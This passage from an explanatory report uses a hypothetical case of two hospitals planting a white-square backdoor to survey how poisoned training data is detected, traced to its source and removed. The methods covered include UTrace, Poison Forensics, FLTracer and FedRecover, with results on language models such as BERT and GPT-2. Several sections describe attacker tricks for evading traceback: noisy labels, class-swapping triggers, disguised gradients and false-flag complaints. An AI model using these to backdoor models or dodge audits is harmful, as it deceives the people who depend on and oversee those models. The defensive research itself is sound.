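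In tests with three servers on a fast local network, encrypted training of a CIFAR-10 classifier took 15 hours, and Arc's checks added 4.1 minutes. Hashing would have added 9.8 hours and Cerebro's type of commitment about eight days. For BERT, a language model with 85 million parameters, training took 5.4 days and the checks added 11 minutes. These figures assume that the servers follow the protocol. For single predictions, the checks took at least ten times as long as the prediction itself, though still only seconds to a few minutes. A clinic's receipt is 720 bytes per prediction, compared with 5 GB for the CIFAR-10 model using Cerebro's type of commitment.

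The encrypted training therefore adds much more overhead than the receipts. It also needs at least one honest server, and the fastest protocols need an honest majority. If H9 commits to false labels before training, its receipt will still be valid, because Arc only ensures that the same labels are there when someone later checks.

### Hardware that reports which program it runs

Some processors can set aside a protected area of memory that even the machine's owner can't normally read. The chip hashes the program it loads there and signs the hash with a key that traces back to the manufacturer, producing a signed statement called an attestation. The hospitals check that the hash matches that of a program they have reviewed before they send their updates, encrypted so that only the protected program can read them.

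The program can then run Krum or the median on the individual updates at close to normal speed, without zero-knowledge proofs. Attestation could also help at the hospitals. If H9 had to run the agreed training program inside such a chip, the attacker could no longer forge its updates and would have to poison its scans or labels instead.

In return, the hospitals have to trust the chip's manufacturer and design. In 2018, researchers extracted an attestation key from Intel processors with an attack called Foreshadow. Anyone with such a key can sign false statements about what a machine is running. An attestation also doesn't show that the program is free of bugs or that the data it receives are accurate.

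### Proving which data produced a model

If one company trains the model on its own computers, there are no independent servers to check the process. Arc then requires a cryptographic proof of training, which shows that the agreed program produced the model from the committed data and can do so without revealing that data. Garg, Goel and colleagues explored this approach in *Experimenting with Zero-Knowledge Proofs of Training* (2023). It remains demanding because the proof must cover every step of the calculation.

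Proof-of-Learning takes less computation because a checker repeats only parts of the training, but researchers have found ways to fake its logs. Choi, Shavit and Duvenaud tried to prevent this in *Tools for Verifying Neural Models' Training Data* (2023). They have the trainer commit to its random choices in advance, so that it can't search for convenient ones later. They also check whether a saved version of the model fits the examples that the log lists immediately before it. A model temporarily fits the examples it has just been trained on unusually well, so if the saved version doesn't fit them, the log is probably false. Their tests caught all the attacks on Proof-of-Learning known at the time.

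This is statistical evidence, not a mathematical proof, and the checker needs the training data. The hospitals would have to show their scans to someone they all trust, or run the check under encryption. Lycklama and colleagues rejected encryption for Proof-of-Learning because repeating the training under it takes too much computation. Even a perfect proof would show only that H9's model or update came from the dataset it declared, which could include the 200 scans with white squares.

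| Method | What stays hidden | What it proves | Cost |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Secure aggregation | Individual updates | Nothing about any update | About 24 milliseconds and 9 KB per participant to set up the masks for 100 participants |
| RoFL | Individual updates, except their reported lengths | Each update is within a size limit | Rounds take 1.3 to 21 times as long with sampling |
| EIFFeL | Individual updates | Each update passes a public test | 2.4 to 20.5 seconds per round for 100 participants |
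| Armadillo | Individual updates | Each update is within a size limit | Three rounds of messages per sum |
| Cerebro | Training data | The audited dataset is the committed one | Encrypted training, plus one commitment per number |
| Arc | Training data, and the model from outsiders | An audit uses the original data, model and prediction | Encrypted training, plus 4.1 minutes on a 15-hour run |
| Attested hardware | Everything in protected memory | Which program the chip loaded | Special processors, but close to normal speed |
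| Choi and colleagues' tests | Nothing from the checker | The declared data probably produced the model | Repeating part of the training |

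## How is a model's misbehaviour traced back to a contributor?

Traceback means finding the records or participants responsible for a model's error. Suppose the hospitals have trained the classifier on their pooled scans and put it into use. A clinic submits a scan with a small white square in one corner, the classifier labels it "clear", and a biopsy later finds a tumour. Investigators start with the scan, the wrong label and whatever the hospitals stored during training. They rank the 100,000 records, or the ten hospitals, by responsibility for the error, and may accuse any that score above a set threshold.

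A lineage record can't produce that ranking, because it leads from the model back through run 12 and dataset version 3 to all 100,000 scans and all ten hospitals. Every scan affected the parameters during training, so Shan, Bhagoji and colleagues (2022) point out in *Poison Forensics* that each one may have contributed to the error. Once another method has identified the suspicious scans, the lineage record shows who supplied them.

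Removing one scan at a time and retraining, much as RONI does, doesn't work either, because the remaining 399 of the 400 scans with white squares would teach the backdoor just as well. There are far too many possible groups of scans to test them all. Shan and colleagues also tried influence functions, a standard way to estimate how much one training record affects one prediction. On a backdoored CIFAR-10 classifier, precision (the share of flagged records that are poisoned) and recall (the share of poisoned records that are flagged) were both below 69%. On the much larger ImageNet dataset, the calculation had not finished after 15 days.

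### Clearing innocent records in groups

Poison Forensics, the first traceback method for poisoned neural networks according to its developers, looks for groups of records it can rule out:

1. For each record, calculate the gradient that would make the model unsure about it, meaning that it gives every class the same probability. Records with similar gradients have similar effects on the model.
2. Split the records into two clusters with similar gradients.
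3. Make the model approximately unlearn one cluster, and then check the reported error again. If the model is at least as confident in the wrong answer as before, the cluster is innocent and the investigator sets it aside.
4. Split the remaining records again, and continue until it is impossible to clear any more.

Exact unlearning would mean retraining without the cluster. To save time, Shan and colleagues instead train the existing model a little further, minimising

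Σ (removed records) ℓ(F(x), u) + Σ (other records) ℓ(F(x), y)

Here F(x) is the model's output, y is the record's label, u is the output that gives every class equal probability, and ℓ is the loss. The left-hand sum pushes the model's output on the removed records toward u, and the right-hand sum keeps the model accurate on the rest.

In one backdoor test on CIFAR-10, the model's loss measured against the wrong answer was 0.09, which means it gave that answer a probability of about 91%. The loss was 0.02 (about 98%) after the model unlearned a clean cluster, and 6.91 (about 0.1%) after it unlearned a poisoned one. Removing the clean records made the wrong answer slightly more likely because those records had trained the model towards the right answer.

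The tests covered nine combinations of attack and dataset, with 1,000 errors for each. Precision was at least 98.4% and recall at least 96.8% in every combination. A trace took from two minutes, for 762 photographs of faces, to three and a half hours, for 2.6 million. The poisoned records that the method missed did little harm. When the trigger was a pair of glasses, removing the missed records lowered the attack's success rate by 0.08%, while removing the same number of randomly chosen poisoned records lowered it by 1.02%.

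If the method did as well at the hospitals as in its worst test, it would flag about 387 of the 400 poisoned scans and about six clean ones. The lineage record would then show that nearly all the flagged scans came from H9 and H10, and possibly a few from H3, so the hospitals shouldn't exclude a member just because one of its scans was flagged.

Attackers who know the method can try to disguise their poisoned records as honest ones, but this weakened the attacks. In a face recognition test, moving the poisoned records' gradients closer to honest ones cut the backdoor's success rate from 99.5% to 28.3%, while precision fell only to 95.9%. Adding 10,000 harmless records to blur the boundary cut the success rate to 21% and precision to 94.1%.

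The hospitals' case is harder than most of these tests in one respect, because 0.4% of the hospitals' training records were poisoned, compared with 10% in the tests with ordinary backdoors. The investigator also needs the complete training data, which the hospitals may have deleted or never shared.

### Removing one hospital at a time

When hospitals train a model together under encryption, clustering individual records takes a lot of computation because every round has to process the whole dataset. Skipping the cleared records would reveal which ones they were. A system called Camel avoids this computation by treating each hospital's dataset as one group. According to Rose and colleagues, who call it the only earlier traceback method for encrypted training, Camel makes the model approximately unlearn one hospital's dataset at a time and checks whether the error goes away.

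Testing one owner at a time can fail if two of them hold the same poison. Suppose the hospitals retrain from scratch without H9. The model still learns the backdoor from H10's white squares, so the error remains and H9 looks innocent. The same happens when they retrain without H10. Removing both would correct the error, but testing every pair of hospitals takes 45 training runs, and testing every group of four takes 210.

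Rose and colleagues prove a simplified version of this. Suppose every owner has either a clean dataset or the same poisoned one, and α is the clean share. Training minimises

α · L(clean) + (1 − α) · L(poisoned)

where L is the average loss. If some model has the lowest possible loss on both datasets, it minimises this sum for every α between 0 and 1. Backdoors can fit this description, because a flexible model can read ordinary scans correctly and still call anything with a white square "clear". Removing H9 raises α from 8/10 to 8/9, which changes nothing. Only removing both H9 and H10 raises α to 1, and then the model has no reason to learn the backdoor. The proof assumes that training finds the best possible model, which real training may not do.

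Approximate unlearning copes better with shared poison than exact retraining. It doesn't just leave out H9's white squares but trains the model to be unsure about them, which also weakens what H10 taught it. In the idealised analysis by Rose and colleagues, if the trigger never appears in clean data, the probability of the wrong answer changes from p to

p + r(1/C − p)

where C is the number of classes and r is the share of the poison that the model unlearns. With two classes and p close to 1, unlearning a sole culprit lowers the probability to 0.5. If H9 and H10 each have half of the poison, unlearning H9 lowers it to 0.75, which is still a clear change. Unlearning H1 doesn't lower it at all.

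An attacker can exploit this formula by making the model's backdoored predictions less certain. Suppose H9 and H10 label 52% of their white-square scans "clear" and 48% "tumour". The model then gives "clear" a probability of 0.52 on such scans, so it still classifies them as "clear", but unlearning H9 lowers the probability only to 0.51. This makes H9 hard to distinguish from an honest hospital.

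Another attack makes honest hospitals look responsible for the backdoor. Its trigger makes the model mistake each class for a different one, so the model has to recognise the true class before it can give the planted wrong answer. Unlearning an honest hospital's data can make the model worse at recognising classes, which also disrupts the backdoor.

### Scoring records by the direction of their gradients

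UTrace, the method that Rose and colleagues propose, doesn't remove anything. It compares each training record's gradient with the gradient for the reported scan paired with the wrong answer "clear". If the two point in the same direction, training on the record pushed the model towards that wrong answer. Directions change as the model learns, so UTrace makes the comparison at several checkpoints, which are versions of the model saved during training. The score of record z for the reported error e is

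I(z, e) = Σₜ ηₜ · cos(∇ℓ(wₜ; z), ∇ℓ(wₜ; e))

where wₜ are the model's parameters at checkpoint t and ηₜ is the learning rate at that point. As in FLTrust, a higher cosine means that the two directions agree more closely.

To compare hospitals, UTrace combines each hospital's record scores into one. A plain average hides a small amount of poison. Suppose 10 of a hospital's 10,000 scans are poisoned and score 0.9 each, while the other 9,990 scores average zero. The hospital's average is 10 × 0.9 / 10,000 = 0.0009, which looks like chance. UTrace therefore averages only the k highest scores:

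sᵢ = (1/k) × (sum of hospital i's k highest scores)

With k = 10, the poisoned hospital scores 0.9. If an honest hospital's ten highest scores average 0.3, the difference is obvious.

Copying a poisoned record doesn't hide it from this method, because a record's score at a given checkpoint depends only on its own gradient and the reported error. Identical scans at H9 and H10 therefore get identical scores.

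If k is 1, a single odd scan can make an honest hospital look guilty, and if k is too large, ordinary scans dilute the poison again. Rose and colleagues mostly used 32 for photographs. With four malicious owners and an ordinary backdoor, raising k from 32 to 64 cut the share of malicious owners caught from nearly 100% to under 40%. But 256 worked best against an attack that mislabels one cluster of similar photographs. Investigators may not know which kind of attack they face when they choose k.

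### How well UTrace did

Rose and colleagues tested ten attacks on four datasets: CIFAR-10, pictures of clothing, film reviews, and features of computer programs that may be malware. Most tests had ten data owners, one to four of them malicious. Each trace started from a single error. To set the threshold for an accusation, the researchers trained models without poison, scored the owners on those models' ordinary errors, and chose a value that would produce false alarms 0.1% of the time.

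The table shows the percentage of malicious owners that each method caught on CIFAR-10. "Unlearning" is the approximate removal of one owner at a time, as in Camel.

| Attack | UTrace, 2 malicious | UTrace, 4 malicious | Unlearning, 2 malicious | Unlearning, 4 malicious |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Ordinary backdoor | 99.4 | 95.5 | 100 | 100 |
| Backdoor with noisy labels | 99.2 | 95.3 | 5.6 | 0 |
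| Backdoor that swaps all classes | 99.7 | 78.3 | 58.4 | 18.7 |
| Class-swapping backdoor with noisy labels | 99.3 | 90.0 | 1.3 | 0.2 |
| One cluster of images mislabelled | 63.5 | 24.0 | 54.8 | 1.6 |
| Clean-label attack on one image | 18.8 | 0 | 8.3 | 0 |
| Clean-label backdoor | 26.1 | 0.2 | 47.2 | 9.4 |

UTrace was far better than unlearning against the attacks designed to defeat unlearning. Against the ordinary backdoor, unlearning caught every malicious owner but also flagged honest ones more often than intended. With one malicious owner, it flagged 2.5% of honest owners, compared with 0.02% for UTrace.

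Both methods did badly against clean-label attacks, in which the poison makes up 1% of the training data and resembles honest records. UTrace nevertheless ranked a malicious owner first in every test of the clean-label attack on a single image. With four malicious owners, the same scores never passed the threshold for an accusation. Investigators can use such a ranking to decide where to look first, but someone always ranks first, even if nobody poisoned the data.

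Results on the other data varied as much. With four malicious owners, UTrace caught between 34% and 85% of them in four backdoor attacks on film reviews, while unlearning caught under 5%. UTrace caught 98.4% in one attack on the malware classifier but only 1.6% in another.

The test results may not apply to the hospitals. The tests spread the data almost evenly among the owners, so they don't show whether a children's hospital would receive unusually high scores. The attacks on CIFAR-10 also poisoned between 1% and 5% of the data, at least 2.5 times the hospitals' 0.4%.

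UTrace can also miss an attack if it saves the wrong checkpoints. It has to choose them during training, before anyone has seen the error, and currently spaces them evenly. Rose and colleagues suggest that a future attack might also damage the part of the network that extracts image features, influencing the wrong answer only indirectly. The poisoned records' gradients might then not align with the reported error, though nobody has demonstrated such an attack.

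### What the hospitals would have to store

UTrace needs the training records' gradients but not the records themselves, so the hospitals can save the gradients during training and delete the scans afterwards. But complete gradients would take up too much space, since a model with a million parameters, 100,000 scans and 50 checkpoints would require about 20 terabytes at four bytes per number.

Rose and colleagues reduce this in two ways. They use only the gradients of the network's last layer or two, which vary the most between records. They then multiply each gradient by a random matrix that shortens it to 64 numbers, or 8 for the clothing pictures. On average, this preserves the products between gradients used to calculate the cosine. With 64 numbers per gradient, the hospitals would need to store 3,200 numbers per scan, or about 1.3 gigabytes in total, plus the 50 saved models and the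 random matrices.

In encrypted training, the organisations that own the model hold all this information as random-looking shares. UTrace reveals scores only for whole datasets, because scores for individual records could show whether a particular patient's scan was in the training data.

UTrace took 374 hours to prepare the gradients for CIFAR-10 under encryption, compared with 696 hours for Camel's preparation. These figures assume that the servers follow the protocol. Each trace then took 44 to 48 seconds on a fast local network, but about 105 minutes over a simulated long-distance connection. With stronger protection against servers that break the protocol, a trace on the local network took 187 to 217 seconds, compared with 27 for Camel. Camel is faster at this step because it runs the reported image through one prepared model per owner, whereas UTrace calculates a gradient at every checkpoint.

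### Tracing from updates when the scans stay at the hospitals

In federated learning, the server never has the scans, so it has to trace errors from the updates or models that participants send. Jia, Fang and colleagues (2025) introduced FLForensics for this purpose in *Tracing Back the Malicious Clients in Poisoning Attacks to Federated Learning*. Like UTrace, it starts from an input that the deployed model misclassified. They prove that it can accurately separate malicious from honest participants, but only for attacks that fit a formal definition of poisoning. They also report successful tests on five datasets, including against attackers who adapted to the method. FLForensics is meant for cases where the defences used during training have failed, which often happened in their experiments when participants' data differed greatly or many participants were malicious.

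*TraceFL* (Gill, Anwar and Gulzar, 2023), called ProvFL in an earlier version, creates a kind of lineage record for a single prediction. It relies on the shared model being a weighted average of the participants' models. Each neuron, a small unit of the network, multiplies its inputs by weights and adds up the results, so its total splits exactly into one part per participant.

Suppose three hospitals have equal influence, and their weights for one neuron with a single input are 0.9, 0.1 and 0.2. The shared model's weight is the average, 0.4. If the input is 2, the neuron's total is 0.8, of which the hospitals contributed 0.60, 0.07 and 0.13. TraceFL continues from there:

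1. Use the gradient to measure how strongly each neuron affects the model's answer for this input.
2. Multiply each hospital's part of the neuron by that gradient, and by a factor that gives later layers more importance.
3. Add up the results for all neurons to get each hospital's total.
4. Convert the totals into positive scores that sum to 1.

The method works for image classifiers and for language models such as GPT, and needs no changes to the participants' software. However, the server has to hold each participant's model, which ordinary secure aggregation prevents.

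Gill and colleagues tested TraceFL on six datasets, including 107,180 images of colon tissue and 58,830 abdominal CT images. Each round used ten participants from a pool of between 100 and 1,000. They counted a participant as responsible for a correct prediction if its training data included examples of the predicted class, and TraceFL identified such a participant 99.1% of the time on average. In other tests, one of ten participants had trained on data with one class relabelled as another, and TraceFL found that participant 99.3% of the time. An earlier method, FedDebug, averaged 32% on the image datasets, but it was designed to find faults in a participant's whole model, not to explain one prediction.

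Finding one participant with flipped labels is simpler than tracing the backdoor shared by H9 and H10. TraceFL also splits the model from a single round into each participant's contribution. All ten hospitals start that round from the same shared model, so a backdoor planted earlier is already present in the models they send back. TraceFL could then assign part of the responsibility to hospitals that only received the backdoor.

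FLTracer looks for attackers during training instead of starting from a reported error. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *FLTracer*, examine four features of each update:

| Feature | Attack it mainly detects |
| --- | --- |
| The signs of the numbers | Updates with reversed signs |
| How each number ranks among the participants' values | Added noise, optimised forgeries and oversized backdoor updates |
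| The final layer, which chooses the class | Flipped labels |
| The layers that extract image features | Most other backdoors |

FLTracer also compares each participant with its own past, to avoid mistaking unusual hospitals for attackers. It uses a Kalman filter, a method for predicting the next state of a changing system, to estimate how the participant's feature-extracting layers should look in the next round. A sudden switch to backdoored data doesn't fit this prediction, so FLTracer can detect it without flagging a children's hospital that has always been different.

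The Kalman filter works best if the attacker behaves honestly at first. If H9 sends backdoored updates from the beginning, the filter has no sudden change to detect, although comparing H9 with other hospitals may still expose it. An honest hospital's updates may also change abruptly if it buys new scanners. Zhang and colleagues accept losing such participants to keep poisoned updates out.

On six datasets with seven types of model, FLTracer detected an average of more than 96.88% of malicious updates and wrongly flagged fewer than 2.67% of honest ones when participants' data differed. It also correctly identified the attack for 93.75% of attacks that aimed to reduce accuracy and 80% of backdoors.

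With eight honest hospitals, a false alarm rate of 2.67% would still mean about 21 wrongly flagged updates over 100 rounds. If the false alarms were independent, each hospital would have a 93% chance of at least one. A false alarm does little harm if the server only ignores the flagged update, and FLTracer's decisions apply only to the current round. But a rule that permanently excluded a hospital after one flag would eventually remove nearly all the honest ones.

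### Ordinary errors that look like attacks

Most of a classifier's errors have nothing to do with poisoning. If the hospitals' model classifies 10,000 scans a year with 95% accuracy, it makes 500 errors. Suppose all of them are traced, using a threshold at which each honest hospital has a 0.1% chance of being wrongly accused for each error. With eight honest hospitals, that gives about four false accusations a year. If the white square caused only two of the 500 errors, perfect tracing would give four correct accusations, two each against H9 and H10, so about half of all accusations would be false.

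Poison Forensics includes a test for ordinary errors. If poison caused the error, unlearning a large innocent cluster should leave the wrong answer in place. An ordinary error usually depends on a delicate balance among all the records, so unlearning either of the first two clusters should disturb it. If the method can't clear either cluster, it stops and attributes the error to something other than poison. Shan and colleagues tried this on 500 ordinary errors and on 2,000 images that they had altered after training to fool a clean model, and the method never mistook any of them for poisoning. But with no mistakes in 500 ordinary errors, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as about 0.6%, more than the 0.1% in the example above.

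Even a correct trace can lead to an innocent hospital, because honest data can also contribute to a wrong prediction. Suppose H4 contributed most of the honest examples of a harmless cyst, and the classifier mistakes a tumour for that cyst. TraceFL would probably rank H4 first, since it looks for the participants that taught the model the predicted class. H4's labels might all be correct, and excluding H4 would make the classifier worse at recognising cysts.

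Investigators learn more from tracing errors on different kinds of scan that share only the suspected trigger than from repeating the trace on similar scans. If an honest hospital scores highly because its scanner produces an unusual contrast, it may score highly on similar scans each time.

### Complaints meant to frame someone

A false complaint can cause traceback to implicate an honest hospital. Someone might submit a healthy scan that closely resembles H3's healthy scans, receive the correct answer "clear", and claim that the patient had a tumour. UTrace would then look for records that led the model to answer "clear", and H3's healthy scans would score highly. A more skilled attacker could alter a real tumour scan until the classifier misread it and H3 appeared responsible.

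Rose and colleagues assume that complaints are honest, and suggest that cryptographic commitments could help when they aren't. A receipt like Arc's would prove that the classifier gave this answer for this scan, but not that the patient had a tumour or that nobody had altered the scan before submitting it. To check those things, the hospitals would need the biopsy result and the original file from the clinic's machine.

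Shan and colleagues acknowledge that their method is vulnerable to such "false flag" attacks. They expect these to be difficult, because the attacker has to fool the classifier and the tracing method at once and would need access to the training data, but they didn't test this. A malicious insider at the hospitals might have that access.

### What evidence should an exclusion require?

Shan and colleagues want a person to confirm the result before any lasting decision, and say investigators can assign blame only if they also have reliable, tamper-resistant lineage records. Ignoring one suspicious update is easy to reverse, so a high score may be enough to justify it. Permanently excluding a hospital deprives the other contributors of its honest data and could damage its reputation, so it should require evidence from outside the tracing method.

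The investigators could add the white square to new tumour scans that the classifier reads correctly and check whether the answers change to "clear". As a control, they could add a grey circle to the same scans instead. If only the square changes the answers, the model almost certainly associates it with "clear", and the error no longer looks isolated.

They could then retrain without any of the suspicious records, including those from H9 and H10, because either hospital's copies could keep the backdoor in place if only the other's were removed. If this eliminates the backdoor, but removing the same number of similar scans from honest hospitals instead does not, they have good evidence that the suspicious records caused it.

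It is still unclear who altered the records. Someone has to look at the scans and compare their labels with the biopsies, and H9 should have a chance to explain any discrepancy. If the lineage record shows that the same contractor's account changed the labels at both hospitals at 02:14 on a Sunday, the hospitals may only need to revoke that account's access, whoever was using it.

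## What can be repaired once a poisoned source is found?

Suppose the investigators have confirmed that the white-square backdoor came from scans supplied by H9 and H10. Revoking the contractor's account prevents new damage, but the classifier still labels tumour scans containing the white square "clear", and other models built from it may do the same. The hospitals have to find everything derived from the bad scans, then decide how much of it to retrain.

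### Following the graph forward

The search starts at H9's scans and follows every arrow in the lineage graph forward until it reaches nothing new. The result might look like this, with a second branch for H10:

```
H9's scans --> dataset v3 --> run 12 --> saved checkpoints
                                 |
                                 +--> model G --> G fine-tuned for a clinic

|

+--> labels for 50,000 new scans --> dataset v4 --> model K
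```

The NSA warns that bad data can compromise both a model and any models built on it, and advises developers to track training data through model lineages. Model K is the easiest to miss because the dataset it was trained on, v4, may contain no scans from H9. But G labelled that dataset, and would have labelled any tumour with a white square "clear". Synthetic scans generated by a compromised model can pass on the problem in the same way.

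Besides the dataset versions behind each run, the search depends on someone having recorded the later arrows as they came into being:

- Each checkpoint names its run and round. In federated training, the server also logs which hospitals contributed to each round.
- Each fine-tuned or compressed model contains the hash of the model it started from.
- Each synthetic or machine-labelled record names the model that produced it.
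- A distribution list shows who received copies.

If the clinic downloaded G, fine-tuned it and recorded nothing, the graph won't lead to its model. Comparing hashes won't help either, because fine-tuning changes the file.

A model derived from H9's scans does not necessarily have the backdoor, so the hospitals should test each such model on tumour scans with a white square added. Passing this test rules out only a backdoor triggered by that square. If the clinic's model fails, the clinic should wait for a repaired G and then repeat its fine-tuning on it.

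### What counts as removing the poison

*Position* (Yoon, Jun and No, 2026) sets out the usual standard for machine unlearning, which means removing data from a model. Let D be the training data and F the part to forget. Unlearning is exact if the resulting model has the same probability distribution as a model trained from scratch on D without F. The comparison is between distributions because training involves random choices. Approximate unlearning allows the two distributions to differ by up to a chosen tolerance.

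This standard suits a patient who withdraws one scan. It can fail for poison, because F contains only the poison that investigators have found. If they miss H10's altered scans, retraining without H9's will leave the backdoor in place, as in the traceback example. Schoepf, Mozer and colleagues explain in *Redirection for Erasing Memory (REM)* (2025) that this problem is worst for regular patterns such as triggers, which a model can learn from a few leftover examples. Leftover random label errors mostly affect only the records that contain them.

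The hospitals can reduce this risk by removing whole sources. If they exclude everything from H9 and H10, they lose 19,600 unaltered scans but don't have to find every altered one.

### Retraining from the start or from a checkpoint

Suppose the ten hospitals trained their classifier by federated learning over 2,000 rounds, which took 20,000 updates. Retraining from scratch with the eight honest hospitals takes 16,000 updates and removes all influence of H9 and H10, provided the starting model is clean too.

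If H9 and H10 joined after round 1,500, the server can go back to the checkpoint from that round. The other eight hospitals then repeat only the last 500 rounds, which takes 4,000 updates, and the guarantee is just as strong. But if all ten hospitals started together, the only safe checkpoint is the untrained model.

Rolling the model back to the start of the attack, instead of to the day H9 joined, would preserve more of the training. However, the server usually doesn't know in which round the attack began. A log entry for 02:14 on a Sunday shows when one label was changed, but H9 may have sent forged updates before then.

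### Retraining only the affected part

SISA ("sharded, isolated, sliced, aggregated"), introduced in *Machine Unlearning* (2019), prepares for deletions before training begins. Like partition-and-vote, it splits the data into parts, called shards, and trains a separate model on each, but it also divides each shard into slices. Each model starts training on one slice and adds the others one at a time, and the operator saves the model before each addition. To delete a record, the operator returns to the version saved before that record's slice was added and retrains only that shard's model from there, without the record.

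With one shard per hospital, the operator can remove H9 and H10 without any retraining by deleting their two models and combining the votes of the other eight.

Slices help if the hospitals want to keep H9's good scans. Suppose H9's shard has ten slices of 1,000 scans in date order, and all the altered scans are in the last two. If every stage makes the same number of passes over its data, the ten stages process 1 + 2 + … + 10 = 55 slices per pass. The repair repeats only the last two stages, which account for 19 of those slices, so it takes about 35% of the work of training H9's model, or 3.5% of the work of training all ten models.

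These savings depend on sharding by source. When operators can't predict deletions, SISA assigns records to shards and slices at random, according to *An Introduction to Machine Unlearning* (2022). With ten random shards, each would contain about 40 of the 400 altered scans, and the first slice of nearly every shard would contain at least one, so the operator would have to retrain almost everything. SISA is faster if the operator knows in advance which groups are likely to need deletion, according to *To Be Forgotten or To Be Fair* (2023). A hospital is a natural group to choose.

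Like partition-and-vote, SISA loses accuracy and is vulnerable to a poisoned download. For large pretrained models, exact methods can often remove only the fine-tuning data, not the original training data (*Towards Lifecycle Unlearning Commitment Management*, 2025).

### Rebuilding a federated model from stored updates

Ordinary federated training produces one model, with no shards to retrain separately. Cao, Jia and colleagues (2022), in *FedRecover*, replay the training without the attackers and estimate most of the updates:

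1. During the original training, the server saves the shared model and every hospital's update in each round.
2. Once investigators have identified H9 and H10, the server discards their updates and starts again from the original untrained model.
3. For the first 20 rounds, the eight remaining hospitals compute real updates.
4. After that, the server mostly estimates what each hospital would have sent.
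5. It still asks for real updates every tenth round, in the last five rounds, and whenever an estimate contains an unusually large number.

The server can't simply reuse the old updates, because each was a response to a model that H9 and H10 had already influenced. In tests, doing so produced models that were close to random guessing. FedRecover corrects each old update for the difference between the two models:

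ĝ = ḡ + H(ŵ − w̄)

Here ḡ is the hospital's stored gradient, w̄ is the stored model from that round, and ŵ is the model in the replay. H describes how quickly the gradient changes with the parameters, and the server estimates it from earlier rounds with real updates.

Suppose H1's loss for a one-parameter model is (w − 1)². Its gradient is 2(w − 1), so H is 2. If the stored model was 0.2, the stored gradient is −1.6. If the replay has reached 0.5, the estimated gradient is −1.6 + 2 × (0.5 − 0.2) = −1.0, exactly what H1 would have computed. For a neural network, H is only an approximation and the errors can accumulate, so the server keeps requesting real updates.

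Over 2,000 rounds, each hospital must compute 20 + 5 + 197 = 222 updates, plus any that replace abnormal estimates. Excluding those replacements, eight hospitals compute 1,776 updates in total, about 89% fewer than full retraining requires.

| Remedy | Updates to compute | Guarantee |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full retraining | 16,000 | Removes all influence of H9 and H10 |
| Checkpoint from round 1,500, if they joined then | 4,000 | The same |
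| SISA with one shard per hospital | None | The same, but the result is a vote of eight models |
| SISA with random shards | Work equal to about 16,000 | The same, but the result is a vote of ten models |
| FedRecover | At least 1,776 | Close to full retraining in tests, with a proof for simple models |

Cao and colleagues tested FedRecover on four datasets, with 30 to 100 participants. In one test on handwritten digits, 40 of 100 participants planted a backdoor triggered by white pixels in the bottom right corner, and it worked every time. After either FedRecover or full retraining, the backdoor worked 1% of the time and the model's ordinary error rate was 7%. FedRecover required 88% less work from the participants than full retraining.

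The proof covers plain averaging when the server has found every attacker, and assumes a bowl-shaped loss, which neural networks don't have. If no estimate is wrong by more than M, the distance between the recovered model and the fully retrained one eventually falls to at most

ηM / (1 − √(1 − ημ))

where η is the learning rate and μ the smallest curvature of the loss. For small learning rates this is about 2M/μ, so better estimates bring the model proportionally closer.

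An attacker the investigators missed can attack again in the rounds that use real updates. Even then, FedRecover mostly matched full retraining, but with plain averaging it fell short once 40% or more of the attackers had escaped detection. Missing H10 would leave 50% of the attackers undetected.

The server also needs a lot of storage. For a model with a million parameters at four bytes each, the hospitals' 20,000 updates take up 80 GB and the 2,000 shared models another 8 GB.

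### Why approximate unlearning often leaves poison behind

Many approximate unlearning methods adjust the finished model to try to avoid retraining it. For traceback, the adjustment only has to change the model's answer on one reported scan, but a repair has to remove the poison's effect on every scan.

Pawelczyk, Di and colleagues (2024), in *Machine Unlearning Fails to Remove Data Poisoning Attacks*, tested eight unlearning methods on an image classifier (ResNet-18, trained on CIFAR-10) and a language model (GPT-2 with 355 million parameters, fine-tuned on film reviews). They poisoned 1.5% to 2.5% of the training data, then gave each method the complete list of poisoned records, which investigators would rarely have, and up to 10% of the computation used for the original training.

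The table shows test accuracy in per cent on CIFAR-10 after an attack that used 750 poisoned images to lower overall accuracy.

| Model | Accuracy |
| --- | --- |
| Poisoned, no repair | 81.7 |
| Further training on the clean records | 87.7 |
| SCRUB, which moves the model away from its old answers on poisoned records only | 85.5 |
| Further training of the last layers only | 71.2 |
| Last layers retrained from scratch | 49.9 |
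| Reversed training steps on the poisoned records | 10.0 |
| Trained without the poison | 89.2 |

Further training on clean records repaired most of the damage in this test, but it typically failed against attacks aimed at chosen images. Reversing training steps reduced the classifier in this test to random guessing. The same method weakened a targeted attack on images, but not a similar one on GPT-2. None of the eight methods removed every kind of poison.

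A standard privacy test would have missed many of these failures. It checks whether the model's loss on a record is low enough to suggest that the record was in the training data, and most of the unlearning methods passed. Pawelczyk and colleagues therefore added faint random noise to some training images and kept a copy of it. After unlearning, they measured how closely the model's gradient with respect to each clean image aligned with the noise added to that image. A model trained without the noise would show no alignment on average, but the unlearned models still showed some.

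The researchers offer two explanations, which they tested on simple linear models. The first is that poison moves the parameters further than the same number of ordinary records does, so undoing the change takes more steps than the methods allow. The second is that the change is roughly perpendicular to the direction in which clean records move the parameters, so more training on clean records hardly reverses it. At the hospitals, more training on ordinary scans would do little to change how the classifier responds to a white square.

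### Newer repair methods

Later results have been mixed. *MUBox* (2025), a separate benchmark, found that the success of unlearning varied greatly with the type and setting of the attack, even when the operator had identified the poisoned data. *Mitigating Privacy Risk via Forget Set-Free Unlearning* (2026) reports that the performance of existing methods drops rapidly when investigators have found less than 80% of the manipulated records.

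*Potion* (Schoepf and Foster, 2024) describes a method for repairing a poisoned model. It weakens the parameters that matter most to the known poison and stops when the model no longer gives the planted answers. Later work on REM found that this method suits triggers, which tend to depend on a few parts of the network, but fails on random label errors, which are spread more widely.

REM adds neurons to the network, steers the effects of both identified and undetected bad records into them, and then removes or switches off those neurons. Schoepf and colleagues tested it on two image datasets with between 10% and 100% of the bad records identified. They report that it was the only method to do well on all three of triggers, swapped classes and random label errors.

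Removing a backdoor can also damage the rest of the model. *Subtract the Corruption* (2025) presents CUTS, which estimates how corruption changed the model's parameters and subtracts that change, without using the original training data. The table shows its results for a backdoor in an image model. Each cell gives ordinary accuracy on CIFAR-10, then the backdoor's success rate, both in per cent.

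| Method | 2% of data poisoned | 10% of data poisoned |
| --- | --- | --- |
| No repair | 95.8 / 100 | 95.6 / 100 |
| Fine-tuning | 95.5 / 100 | 95.5 / 100 |
| Potion | 95.3 / 2.3 | 18.2 / 1.0 |
| CUTS | 90.8 / 2.1 | 77.7 / 2.2 |
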